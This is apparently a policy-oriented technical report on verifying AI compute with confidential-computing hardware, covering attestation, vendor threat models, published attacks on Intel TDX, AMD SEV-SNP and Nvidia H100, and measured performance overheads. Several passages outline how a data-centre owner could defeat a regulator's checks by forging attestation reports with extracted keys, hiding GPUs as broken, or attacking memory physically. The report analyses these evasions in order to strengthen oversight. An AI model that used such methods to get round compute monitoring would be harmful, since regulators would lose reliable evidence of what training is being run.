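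None of these checks restricts which programs a GPU may run. A scientist at a monitored data centre could still write and run a new simulation without anyone's approval. The Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data and does not change the machine's settings. Nvidia stressed at launch that the tool could not serve as a kill switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The CAIS Action Fund quotes language in the Chip Security Act that also rules out kill switches. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

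## Do the guarantees hold when the machine's owner is the party being checked?

Location checks, like every other use of attestation, work only while the chip's keys and security hardware are intact. Intel, AMD and Nvidia designed that hardware mainly to protect cloud customers from the machine's operator, and it is much weaker as a way for a regulator to check that operator.

### A different adversary

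Suppose a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine to keep its patient records private from the cloud company. The company has the hardware in its building but has little reason to attack it, because it wants to keep the hospital's business and has signed a service agreement. Misono and colleagues rely on these incentives when they assume that the host will normally keep a customer's virtual machine running.

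Suppose a government limits how large a model the cloud company may train, and uses attestation to check. The company may badly want to break the rule. It has the machines for years, can open them whenever it likes, and might have help from a state's laboratories.

A company that runs its own jobs also controls the software inside the virtual machine. AMD (2020) treats its chip, its Secure Processor and the virtual machine itself as fully trusted. That makes sense when the virtual machine belongs to the hospital, but here it belongs to the party under suspicion. Gu and colleagues list several known weaknesses in Nvidia GPUs that an attacker can typically use only from the same protected environment as the victim. They consider these most serious if an attacker first breaks into the confidential virtual machine, but an owner running its own code already has that access.

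A regulator could get around this by requiring a virtual machine image that it had approved. The owner would then be in the position of a hostile host, which the chip makers planned for, but would still have the hardware.

The regulator doesn't mind if the owner reads its own data. But protected memory can also contain the keys that sign attestation reports, so a flaw that exposes memory may also let the owner forge reports. A flaw that would only breach privacy in the hospital's case could therefore defeat the regulator's whole checking system.

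### What the chip makers exclude

A threat model lists the attacks a product is supposed to resist. The table compares the published threat models for Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100.

| Attack | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile software on the host | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Physically reading memory | Partly covered | Covered when the machine is off, excluded while it runs | "Basic" attacks covered |
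| Physically changing memory | Partly covered at best | Excluded while the machine runs | "Sophisticated" attacks excluded |
| Refusing to run the job | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Intel (2026) rates TDX's protections separately for software and physical attacks. For software attacks, it lists "Yes" for secrecy, integrity and protection against replay (putting old memory contents back). For physical attacks, it lists "Partial" for secrecy, "No" for replay protection, and either "No" or "Partial" for integrity, depending on which of TDX's two modes is used.

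Nvidia promises more than the CPU makers do. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) sets the goal that a device attached to the PCIe or memory connections should not be able to leak data or code. However, the H100 relies on the CPU maker to protect the host's memory. AMD does not promise to stop live attacks on that memory, and Intel offers only partial protection, so a system that combines an H100 with either company's CPU guarantees no more than the CPU maker does.

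The "sophisticated" attacks that Nvidia excludes include opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues note that this has a high chance of destroying the chip. That risk is a strong deterrent for someone with one GPU, but an owner with 10,000 could accept losing some. If only one attempt in 20 worked, the owner would ruin an average of 19 GPUs before the first success, or 0.2% of the total.

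All three companies also exclude denial of service, in which the host refuses to run the protected job. Intel calls protection against it "not a security objective" of TDX. The hospital can respond to such an outage by moving to another provider, but a regulator faces an owner who can always avoid an incriminating report by sending none.

If the regulator treated silence as a violation, it would also penalize honest owners whose machines had broken. But if 1% of a company's 100,000 H100s are normally offline for repairs, the company could secretly run 1,000 GPUs and claim they were broken. In Shavit's example, 4,030 H100s took a year to do 1.27 × 10^26 operations, so 1,000 would need about four years. That is slow enough to make this unattractive for the largest training runs, but the 1,000 GPUs could easily handle smaller ones.

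### Failures since 2024

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections, often with the kind of access that an owner has anyway.

- Attackers with physical access to older Intel servers could read data protected by SGX, including attestation keys, and Intel (2025) replied that such attacks were out of scope and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* concerns a loss of both secrecy and integrity to privileged attackers with access to the motherboard, which AMD does not plan to fix because it falls outside the threat model.
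- In October 2025, researchers with physical access exposed encrypted data on current servers from both companies; AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) again ruled out a fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left its earlier position unchanged.
- A flaw in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode (updatable code that controls the processor's own instructions) let a local administrator defeat SEV-SNP's secrecy and integrity, and AMD released updates to fix it.
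- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a way for someone with physical access to potentially run their own code on the Secure Processor, which AMD fixed even though it was outside the threat model.

The vendors' replies make sense for a cloud customer. Intel advises anyone relying on its chips to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and the hospital can follow that advice by choosing a provider with guards and locked rooms. A regulator that followed it would be relying on guards who work for the company it is checking.

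The microcode flaw required administrator rights, which the machine's owner has from the first day. That requirement lowers common severity scores and might make the flaw look less worrying to a cloud customer, but it doesn't stop an owner. An owner would also have the rights needed to exploit AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, another flaw that an administrator could use to compromise a protected virtual machine.

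AMD wrote in 2020 that attacks on live memory were very complex and required significant resources. University teams have since carried them out, so a large company could presumably do the same.

SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the October 2025 attack "also breaks GPU attestation", because Nvidia's system relies on a confidential virtual machine. This is a serious problem for checking AI work, because a regulator would need the CPU's report to learn about the job itself, and these attacks undermine that report.

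### One stolen key

A valid signature normally shows that a report came from a particular chip. But anyone who extracts the chip's attestation key can use another computer to sign a report listing whatever measurements the verifier expects, and the verifier cannot tell this forged report from a real one.

The damage from a stolen key depends on whether the verifier tracks which chip signed each report. Suppose a company must submit a daily report for each of its 10,000 servers. If the regulator only counts valid reports, one stolen key could sign all 10,000. If the regulator has a register of every chip and accepts one report from each, the same key can only falsify the report for one server. The record of chips that CSET wants for location checks could also serve as this register. Some attestation schemes hide which chip signed, to protect privacy, so a regulator could not use them this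 way.

A register doesn't solve the problem if extraction is repeatable. Once a method works on one chip, every other chip of that model is suspect if its owner could have used it. Even honest owners' reports then no longer prove much.

### What revocation and updates can repair

The usual response to a stolen key is to revoke its certificate. Nertney notes that sites with no outside connection can check reports locally but risk using an old list of revoked certificates.

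A stolen key can't be revoked until someone discovers the theft. A cloud company and its customers would want to know if the company's key leaked, but an owner who had extracted a key from its own chip to deceive a regulator would keep quiet and might use the key for years. Even after discovery, revocation would not show which of the chip's earlier reports were false. If the manufacturer suspected widespread theft, it could revoke the certificate for a whole product line, but that would cut off every honest owner of the product.

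Firmware updates can repair more. Before SEV-SNP, AMD's firmware only reported its own version number. SEV-SNP instead ties the chip's signing key to its firmware and microcode versions, so a verifier can reject any version older than the corrected one. The H100 and Google's Titan similarly tie their keys to firmware.

This works well for software flaws, which are common. Misono and colleagues found that 54% of the published vulnerabilities related to SEV-SNP and TDX were in firmware. After AMD fixed the microcode flaw, a virtual machine could confirm from its attestation report that the host had installed the fix. But the repair took time, as AMD published the flaw in February 2025 and didn't add its Zen 5 processors to the affected list until April.

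An update does not help if an attacker has extracted the secret fused into the chip, and it may not help against a physical attack that still works on the new version. A burglar who copied a key during one visit to a data centre would lose access when the key changed, but the owner still has the machine and could repeat the attack to get the new key.

### Seals and inspections

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) acknowledges that commercial security features usually aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It recommends making chips tamper-evident, so any attempt to open or alter them leaves a permanent mark. Tamper-proof hardware, which would resist the attempt, is a later and harder goal. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed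 protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

CNAS also suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. This seems worth doing before any government relies on those features, since finding a flaw this way is much less harmful than learning about it from a violation.

A seal on the GPU alone would not reveal several of the published attacks, because they targeted the server's memory. A seal around the whole server would reveal them, but technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts. Someone the regulator trusts would have to attend these repairs or reseal the machine afterwards.

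A seal is also useless unless someone inspects it. Inspectors can save effort by checking a random sample of machines, and the sample size they need depends on how many machines the owner must tamper with to cheat. If a company with 10,000 servers must tamper with 500 of them, inspecting about 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If it must tamper with only five, inspectors need to examine about 4,500 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore practical only if the owner cannot use one stolen key for many machines, which is another reason to keep a register.

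### Independent roots of trust and detection

A verifier can require signatures from two security chips made by different companies, as Apple does for some components of its service in Google's data centres. An attacker would then need both chips' keys to forge the signatures. If the attacker had a 10% chance of extracting each key, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting both would be 1%.

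Two roots of trust would not be fully independent if the owner had physical access to both chips, because a team that can defeat one is more likely to be able to defeat the other. Two roots protect better against a flawed design or dishonesty from one manufacturer than against a skilled owner with plenty of time.

Other designs accept that an owner may defeat the chip and try to ensure that someone notices. Shavit's snapshots work partly this way, because inspectors later compare them with the developer's records. So does the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a GPU's power cables. A company might forge a report that a server was running approved inference software, but the forgery would not change how much power the server drew. The company would have to fool both systems consistently, which is harder than fooling either one. The probe needs its own seal, because it too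 sits in the owner's building.

Detection takes time, and if inspectors discover a forbidden training run six months after it ends, the developer already has the model and may have copied it. The prospect of being caught can still deter a company that would face large fines or lose its supply of chips, but it does little to stop an owner who has decided the model is worth the punishment.

### Small buyers, large companies and states

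CNAS considers settings that are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The type of owner also matters, because small buyers, large companies and states differ in their skills and in what they stand to lose. The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard would fare.

| Safeguard | Small buyer | Large company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident seal | Strong, if anyone checks it | Useful with inspections | Weak if inspectors cannot enter |
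| Random inspections | Costly for each chip covered | Strong | Depends on a treaty and access |
| Two independent roots | Strong | Moderate | Weak if the state can influence a manufacturer |
| Detection after the event | Moderate | Strong | Depends on what other states would do |

A small buyer with one server probably has no hardware laboratory, so ordinary commercial protection may be enough. The main risk is that someone more skilled sells the buyer forged reports or altered machines. Inspectors can't visit every small site. If they visited 5% of small sites each year, a buyer who cheated for one year would have a 95% chance of avoiding a visit.

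A large company has the skills and money to attack its own chips, but it also has a lot to lose. Its data centres are easy to find, and a government can require it to let inspectors in. Large-scale cheating would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. Seals, a register and random inspections look most useful here, as long as the rules don't depend on any single chip being unbreakable.

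A state can do everything a large company can, and can also turn inspectors away. It could openly break every seal once it no longer cared about being discovered. O'Gara and colleagues rightly treat states as a separate level of difficulty. Current attestation is better treated as a way to gather evidence while a state cooperates than as a way to stop a determined state that no longer does. Some proposals would make chips stop working unless their licence is renewed, but such a state would then attack that mechanism too.

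### Trust in the manufacturer

All of this assumes the manufacturer is honest. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* calls the signing key fused into each GPU the foundation of the attestation chain. According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys every other copy of this private key during manufacturing and keeps only the public key. Outsiders cannot confirm this directly, although an auditor could examine the process.

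Even if Nvidia destroys the copies, it still has the root key and could certify a chip that does not exist. Trail of Bits raised the same problem about Apple's servers. A public log of every certificate would make it harder to add fake chips secretly, but somebody would still have to count the real chips and compare the total with the log.

Nvidia also controls the firmware, the reference values and a service that verifies the reports, so a fault or a dishonest decision in one role could go unnoticed in the others. CSET's concern about conflicts of interest in location checks applies here too.

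Outside reviews help find flaws in these systems. Intel and Microsoft reviewed TDX together and found three vulnerabilities that broke its central security guarantee, either by letting an attacker forge attestation data or by giving the attacker full control of the TDX module. This shows the value of such reviews, but it is less reassuring about products that no outsider has examined. Reviewers also need access to source code, which Google lacked for one part of Intel's system when it reviewed TDX 1.5. Misono and colleagues recommend making this kind of firmware fully open source, as Caliptra does for its root of trust.

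How far an inspector can trust the manufacturer depends on who is checking whom. The US government can inspect Nvidia and prosecute it for lying, so it has fairly good reason to accept Nvidia's signatures when it checks a foreign buyer. A Chinese inspector checking an American laboratory would worry that the US government had ordered Nvidia to certify false reports, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip maker. For an agreement between the two countries, each side would probably want to examine the hardware for itself, add its own root of trust, and use checks that do not depend on the manufacturer's keys, such as power readings.

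## How much does a protected GPU slow AI training and inference?

Published estimates of how much CC mode slows a GPU range from about 1% to more than 40 times. They differ mainly because the jobs and software tested differ, though the largest comes from an experiment that had to imitate a feature Nvidia had not yet released.

CC mode barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU. CC mode cut the speed by 0.2%. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that ran without any help from the CPU took 7,038 milliseconds with CC mode on and 7,029 with it off. Larger slowdowns occur when data or commands cross an encrypted boundary, either between the CPU and the GPU or between two GPUs.

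### A model of the cost

A simple formula captures most of this:

added time = (submissions × added cost per submission) + (encrypted bytes × added cost per byte)

A submission is a command from the CPU to the GPU, usually to launch a GPU kernel. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how long a submission takes on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology, but their method is careful. They ran each job twice on the same machine and disks, changing only whether the GPU was in CC mode and the virtual machine was confidential. Protection added about 12 microseconds per submission, raising the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

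The time added per byte depends on the link. Yin and Wang found that protection slowed large transfers from the CPU to a B300 from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second, which adds about 0.07 seconds per gigabyte. Loading a 60-gigabyte model would therefore take roughly four seconds longer. This delay matters much more to a service that changes models every minute than to one that loads a model and runs it for a week.

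Encryption slows transfers between GPUs less per byte. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18% for direct copies. They reported a loss of about 10% for the joint operations that AI programs use most, but the bandwidths they list imply losses of 13% and 16%. Small messages slow down more, with a short write from one GPU to another taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

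The formula leaves out the time a GPU spends waiting for data. Software normally keeps the GPU computing during transfers, so much of the transfer time adds no delay. If CC mode disrupts this overlap, the GPU sits idle and the actual slowdown exceeds the sum of the two terms.

### One step of a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token requires a pass through all the model's layers, and the CPU may launch several GPU kernels for each layer. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one such pass for a 36-layer model serving eight users, and it makes 181 kernel launches.

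They ran it both with the CPU submitting every launch separately and with a CUDA graph, a recording of the whole sequence that the CPU can submit as one command.

| How the CPU submits the work | Unprotected | Protected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs (140%) |
| One graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs (4%) |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows, so nearly all of the 140% comes from how the CPU sends work to the GPU.

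Dividing the added 3,714 microseconds by 181 launches gives about 20 microseconds per launch, well above the 12 that Asad and Grunseid measured for a single submission. At 12 microseconds, the formula would have predicted only 2,172 microseconds of added time. They describe 12 as a floor, and measured about 31 when the GPU belonged to a protected group of eight. The formula is therefore useful for explaining where the time goes, but forecasting the slowdown on a particular system requires measuring the added time per submission there.

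Real software rarely fits a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, splits the graph at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), which results in about 185 submissions per step. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight users, CC mode cut throughput by 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, about what 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each would add.

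Larger batches reduce this slowdown. Serving 100 users in one step requires far more arithmetic than serving eight, but not many more launches. Asad and Grunseid expect the added time in this example to fall from 50% towards 15% at the batch sizes that commercial services use.

### Results on Blackwell

The table gives Asad and Grunseid's main results for complete jobs. Inference figures are throughput losses, and training figures are extra time per step.

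| Job | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, stock software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, patched software | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, bf16 | 8 | 13% |
| The same model, FP8 | 8 | 24% |
| Training, model of about 43 billion parameters with experts | 8 | 11% |

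BF16 and FP8 are number formats that use 16 and 8 bits. A model "with experts" has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token.

The slowdown in the first row comes from GPU idle time. SGLang, the serving program in this test, normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In CC mode, the program has to wait during the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. With 64 users, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%.

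To fix this, Asad and Grunseid had a separate thread do the waiting. They also made a few other changes, including one that makes up for the timing tools CC mode disables, and the loss almost disappeared. The "under 1%" figure comes from a test that varied the number of users. When they varied the lengths of the questions and answers instead, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

They also write that CC mode does not increase energy use, but this is true only of power draw. In the stock SGLang test with 64 users, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687, but it produced tokens so much more slowly that each took about 29% more energy. The patches should also remove most of this extra energy use, because they keep the GPU busy.

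Software can't fully eliminate the slowdown when a model runs on several GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange encrypted data. How much they exchange depends on how the operator divides the model. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU does part of the arithmetic in each layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before moving on. Protection slowed the 229-billion-parameter model less on four GPUs than on eight, partly because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so the other four added little.

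The performance loss also depends on the type of request, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the user's prompt and relatively little while generating each token of the answer. On eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A service that sorts documents and replies with one word would therefore slow down more than a chatbot that writes long answers.

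Longer prompts can increase or reduce the slowdown from GPU protection. When Asad and Grunseid split one model's attention arithmetic between two GPUs, the slowdown rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, they kept the attention arithmetic for each request on one GPU, and the slowdown fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Splitting the arithmetic may explain the difference, but the tests also used different models and different numbers of GPUs.

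Small differences in these tables deserve some caution. Asad and Grunseid repeated the main four-GPU and eight-GPU inference tests five times, but ran most of the other settings for that model once, with an error of about two percentage points. They also found that an earlier test could leave a GPU in a bad state. One early run showed a 16% loss on a job whose real loss was 2%. After that, they restarted the machine before every measurement.

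### Why other Blackwell studies disagree

NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on the B300 when running a 397-billion-parameter model with patched software. The average loss across its 14 combinations of prompt length and number of users is 3.9%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the best case.

Yin and Wang also tested the B300, with vLLM as most people would install it, and found losses of 13% to 27% under heavy load but only 1.1% under light load. When requests arrive slowly enough, the GPU can do the added work in time it would otherwise spend idle, so users barely notice it.

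They explain the losses differently from Asad and Grunseid. When they turned graphs off, protected and unprotected runs slowed equally, which suggests that launches were not the problem. They traced almost all of one 26% loss to small copies from the CPU to the GPU. The program made 1,138 of these copies, and CC mode lengthened each from 32 to 1,389 microseconds, which accounted for 1.54 seconds of the 1.56-second slowdown.

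Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, found that launches took up to 5.31 times as long in CC mode, which supports Asad and Grunseid on that point. Either launches or small copies can probably account for most of the slowdown, depending on the program. Each adds a fixed delay per crossing, so the formula covers both if "submissions" includes small copies. An engineer trying to speed up a particular system still needs to know which one is causing most of the delay.

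The fix that Yin and Wang tested most widely is a single setting. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while results from the last one are still coming back. Turning this off makes an unprotected GPU slower but a protected one faster:

| vLLM setting | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

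With overlap off in both runs, protection slows the work by only 1%. But someone without protection would leave overlap on, so the fairer comparison is 4,104 with protection against 4,522 without it, a loss of 9%. Any claim that CC mode causes almost no slowdown should be checked to see whether the unprotected run used its best settings.

Yin and Wang also moved the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, this raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The change closed about half of the gap and brought the protected GPU to 92% of normal throughput, although they describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, and they had to return the machine before they could repeat this test.

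Tinfoil (2026), another company that sells confidential AI services, measured a similar range of slowdowns on Blackwell. The delay between tokens grew by about 1% with software designed for CC mode. With ordinary software, it grew by about 30% on a busy GPU and by more than 100% with few users. Confidential.ai, Phala (where Yin and Wang work), Tinfoil and Nvidia all benefit if customers adopt confidential computing, so their bad results for ordinary software are more credible than their best results for tuned software, which outsiders should try to reproduce.

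### Inference on the H100 and H200

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that protection reduced throughput by less than 7% for most requests to a single H100, a GPU from Nvidia's previous generation. The loss was 6.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 4.6% for one with 14 billion, and about zero for one with 70 billion.

In the last result, the 70-billion-parameter model was compressed to fit on one GPU, using a method that left it producing only about 2.5 tokens per second. At that speed, a few extra microseconds per launch are negligible. Users also notice the wait for the first token, which grew by 18% to 19% for the two smaller models.

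In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported similar losses of 4% to 8% for a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented H100. Intel supplied hardware and support for the study, though the rented machine had an AMD processor. As in the Blackwell tests, the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts.

Later studies found larger slowdowns. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google's cloud for Anonym, a Mozilla company. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as percentages of the protected speed. As percentages of the unprotected speed, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

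In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger model also reached its limit sooner with protection. Its throughput stopped growing at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without protection. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without, because only the protected system was overloaded. A company that tested its service only under light load could miss this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity and then measuring the real workload.

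Schambach and colleagues, whose system hashes AI applications as they run, report a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% from CC mode alone on an H200. They used a small model, short prompts and fast software, so the GPU finished each step quickly and fixed delays made up a large share of the time.

The same effect could increase CC mode's percentage overhead as GPUs get faster. Zhu and colleagues measured larger losses on the H200 than on the older H100 for all three models. Yin and Wang's software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. If protection adds one millisecond to a 10-millisecond step, the overhead is 10%. On a GPU that did the same arithmetic in four milliseconds, the overhead would be 25%, unless Nvidia also made the crossings faster. Nvidia advertises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" for the Rubin generation in *Confidential AI Solutions*,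 but buyers should wait for measurements with CC mode on and off.

### Moving whole models

The largest measured slowdowns in inference come from jobs that keep moving large amounts of data onto the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with room for only one at a time. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, which means protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the protected GPU answered about 50% of requests in time and the unprotected one 70%. With an 80-second deadline, both answered more than 90%.

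Better software can load models much faster in CC mode. On a B300 in CC mode, vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds, mainly by opening several protected channels in parallel and preparing them beforehand. Both times were measured in CC mode, so the 34-fold difference shows how poorly the default method suits that mode, though Yin and Wang call it a slowdown from CC mode itself.

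Programs that fetch data piecemeal from the CPU's memory can slow down far more. Yang and colleagues measured one GPU kernel that took about 164,000 times as long in CC mode with unified memory, a feature that moves data to the GPU only when a program asks for it. Nobody would run an AI service that way, but the slowdown from confidential computing varies too much between programs for a single percentage to be very useful.

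### Training

Training uses the links between GPUs more heavily. In a common method called data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the GPUs must combine their calculated adjustments so that all the copies stay identical. This exchange is called an all-reduce.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, January 2025) estimated how much encryption would slow distributed data-parallel training. With four GPUs, each training iteration took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

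These results were emulated because Nvidia had not released a driver that supported this kind of protected training. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary compute units. When they checked the programs against a real H100 in CC mode, they got within 16%. But the check used only one GPU, so it could not measure how fast Nvidia's hardware would encrypt traffic between GPUs, which was the main source of slowdown in their study.

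Their training method also multiplied the number of encryptions. The GPUs pass pieces of data around a ring, and with *n* GPUs each all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds. In every round, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per iteration, so with four GPUs each one performed:

142 × 2 × (4 − 1) × 2 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions

Each GPU also processed only one example at a time, because the model left no memory for more. The GPUs therefore did little arithmetic relative to the amount of encryption.

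Sending data in fewer, larger pieces reduced the number of exchanges to nine at the best setting. Each exchange took 1.6 times as long, but total encryption time fell by about 90%, and the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. A different training method, which divides the model's weights among the GPUs instead of copying them all to each one, added only 21% to training time on two GPUs.

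Nvidia's products took other approaches. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, and Nvidia advertises "full 8-GPU performance" for it. Blackwell encrypts the traffic with a modest loss of bandwidth, which is why Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 13% for a much larger model. The 41.6 figure is a useful warning about frequent small exchanges, but it is a poor estimate of the slowdown on current hardware.

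The 24% slowdown for FP8 is harder to explain. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a step without protection took 14.5 seconds in FP8 and 13.95 in bf16. Protection added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 to the bf16 step. They argue that FP8 makes the arithmetic faster, so communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step, but the FP8 step was longer even without protection. Something about the FP8 set-up must have caused extra crossings, and a better-tuned version might lose less.

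### The cost of a large training run

Suppose a training run would take one million GPU-hours without protection. With 13% overhead, it would take 1.13 million. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 130,000 hours would cost $390,000. A developer who could not buy more GPU-hours would complete about 88% of the planned training.

Other measurements imply larger increases in GPU-hours. The 24% FP8 overhead would add 240,000 GPU-hours. Tinfoil found that training throughput on Blackwell fell by 18% to 32%, which would add roughly 220,000 to 470,000.

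All of these estimates extrapolate from small tests. Eight GPUs would need about 14 years to supply a million GPU-hours, so a run that size would use hundreds or thousands of GPUs in many machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, and CC mode blocks the direct network transfers that large clusters normally use. The true overhead could therefore be well above 13%, or below it for a run that needs less communication than the tensor parallelism they tested. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of training with and without protection at the scale of a leading AI model.

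### Time spent on attestation

Attestation itself takes little time. Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations of a confidential virtual machine with an H200 and got an average of 1.16 seconds. Checking the application as well brought the total to about 1.18 seconds.

A complete remote check would take longer than theirs. Their verifier ran on the same machine, so no messages had to travel over a network, and they had stored Intel's certificates in advance. They also skipped some checks because the processor was a pre-production model and the verifier did not recognise all of the GPU's measurements. A cluster would have to check many machines, though it could do so in parallel.

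Even if attestation took ten seconds, it would hardly matter for most jobs. According to NVIDIA, it is typically done once at startup and adds no delay to individual requests. A regulator might want it more often, but a machine that stopped for 1.2 seconds every hour would lose only 0.03% of its time. If the regulator needed only signed reports, and not encrypted links and protected memory during the run, the slowdown could be close to zero.

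## How much do trusted execution environments slow scientific codes?

On a single machine, a scientific program usually takes between a few per cent and about 20 per cent longer to run in a well-configured confidential virtual machine. Poor configuration can make it several times slower. There are hardly any measurements for programs that run on many machines at once, as most large simulations do.

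Scientific codes differ from most of the cloud software that chip makers had in mind. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and recalculates each box from its neighbours at every time step. Each calculation is short, so the processor spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Many threads share the work and must wait for each other at the end of each step. If the grid is too big for one machine, several machines must share it and send each other the values along their shared edges in small messages at every step. Akram, Akella and colleagues add in *SoK* that scientific programs often bypass the operating system for speed, for instance by letting the network card copy data straight into a program's memory.

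### Three costs that studies often mix

Some of the slowdown comes from virtualisation itself. Supercomputers usually run jobs directly on the hardware, but SEV-SNP and TDX protect only virtual machines, so a centre that adopts either one has to add a virtualisation layer.

Memory encryption slows a program because the processor must encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. Protected communication slows it because messages between machines must be encrypted and copied through memory that the network card is allowed to read.

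To separate virtualisation from memory encryption, someone has to run the same program directly on the hardware, then in an ordinary virtual machine, then in a confidential one. The two slowdowns multiply:

total slowdown = (ordinary VM time ÷ bare hardware time) × (confidential VM time ÷ ordinary VM time)

Suppose a program takes 1.5 times as long in an ordinary virtual machine as on bare hardware, and 1.1 times as long in a confidential virtual machine as in an ordinary one. Its total slowdown is then 1.5 × 1.1, or 1.65 times. A study would report an overhead of 10% if its baseline was the ordinary virtual machine, and 65% if it was bare hardware. Both figures would be correct, but a supercomputing centre would need the one measured against bare hardware.

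### The first generation of hardware

In *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020), Akram, Giannakou and colleagues made all three runs with AMD SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, on servers with up to 128 cores. Their programs included the NAS Parallel Benchmarks (a long-established set of small programs for testing supercomputers), graph searches, a genetics tool and several simulations.

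With default settings, programs under SEV took 1 to 3.4 times as long as on bare hardware. Most of the extra time came from where the data was placed in memory rather than from encrypting it. A large server has several groups of memory, each close to some of the cores, and Linux normally spreads a program's data among them. SEV makes the encryption depend on the data's physical address, so the host cannot move the data. The host therefore reserved all of the virtual machine's memory at launch, and it put everything in one group. On one server with four groups, 24 cores then had to share one. Spreading the memory evenly across the groups at launch reduced the running time to between 1 and 1.15 times that on bare hardware.

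Virtualisation was a bigger problem for programs that jump around in memory, such as graph searches, which took up to 4 times as long. The worst affected, a search for shortest paths, was just as slow in an ordinary virtual machine as under SEV. Its threads spent a lot of time waiting for one another, which kept triggering slow switches from the virtual machine to the host. With 32 threads instead of 128, the slowdown fell to 1.7 times. A scientist who moved this program to a virtual machine under SEV without reducing the number of threads could easily blame the encryption for the slowdown.

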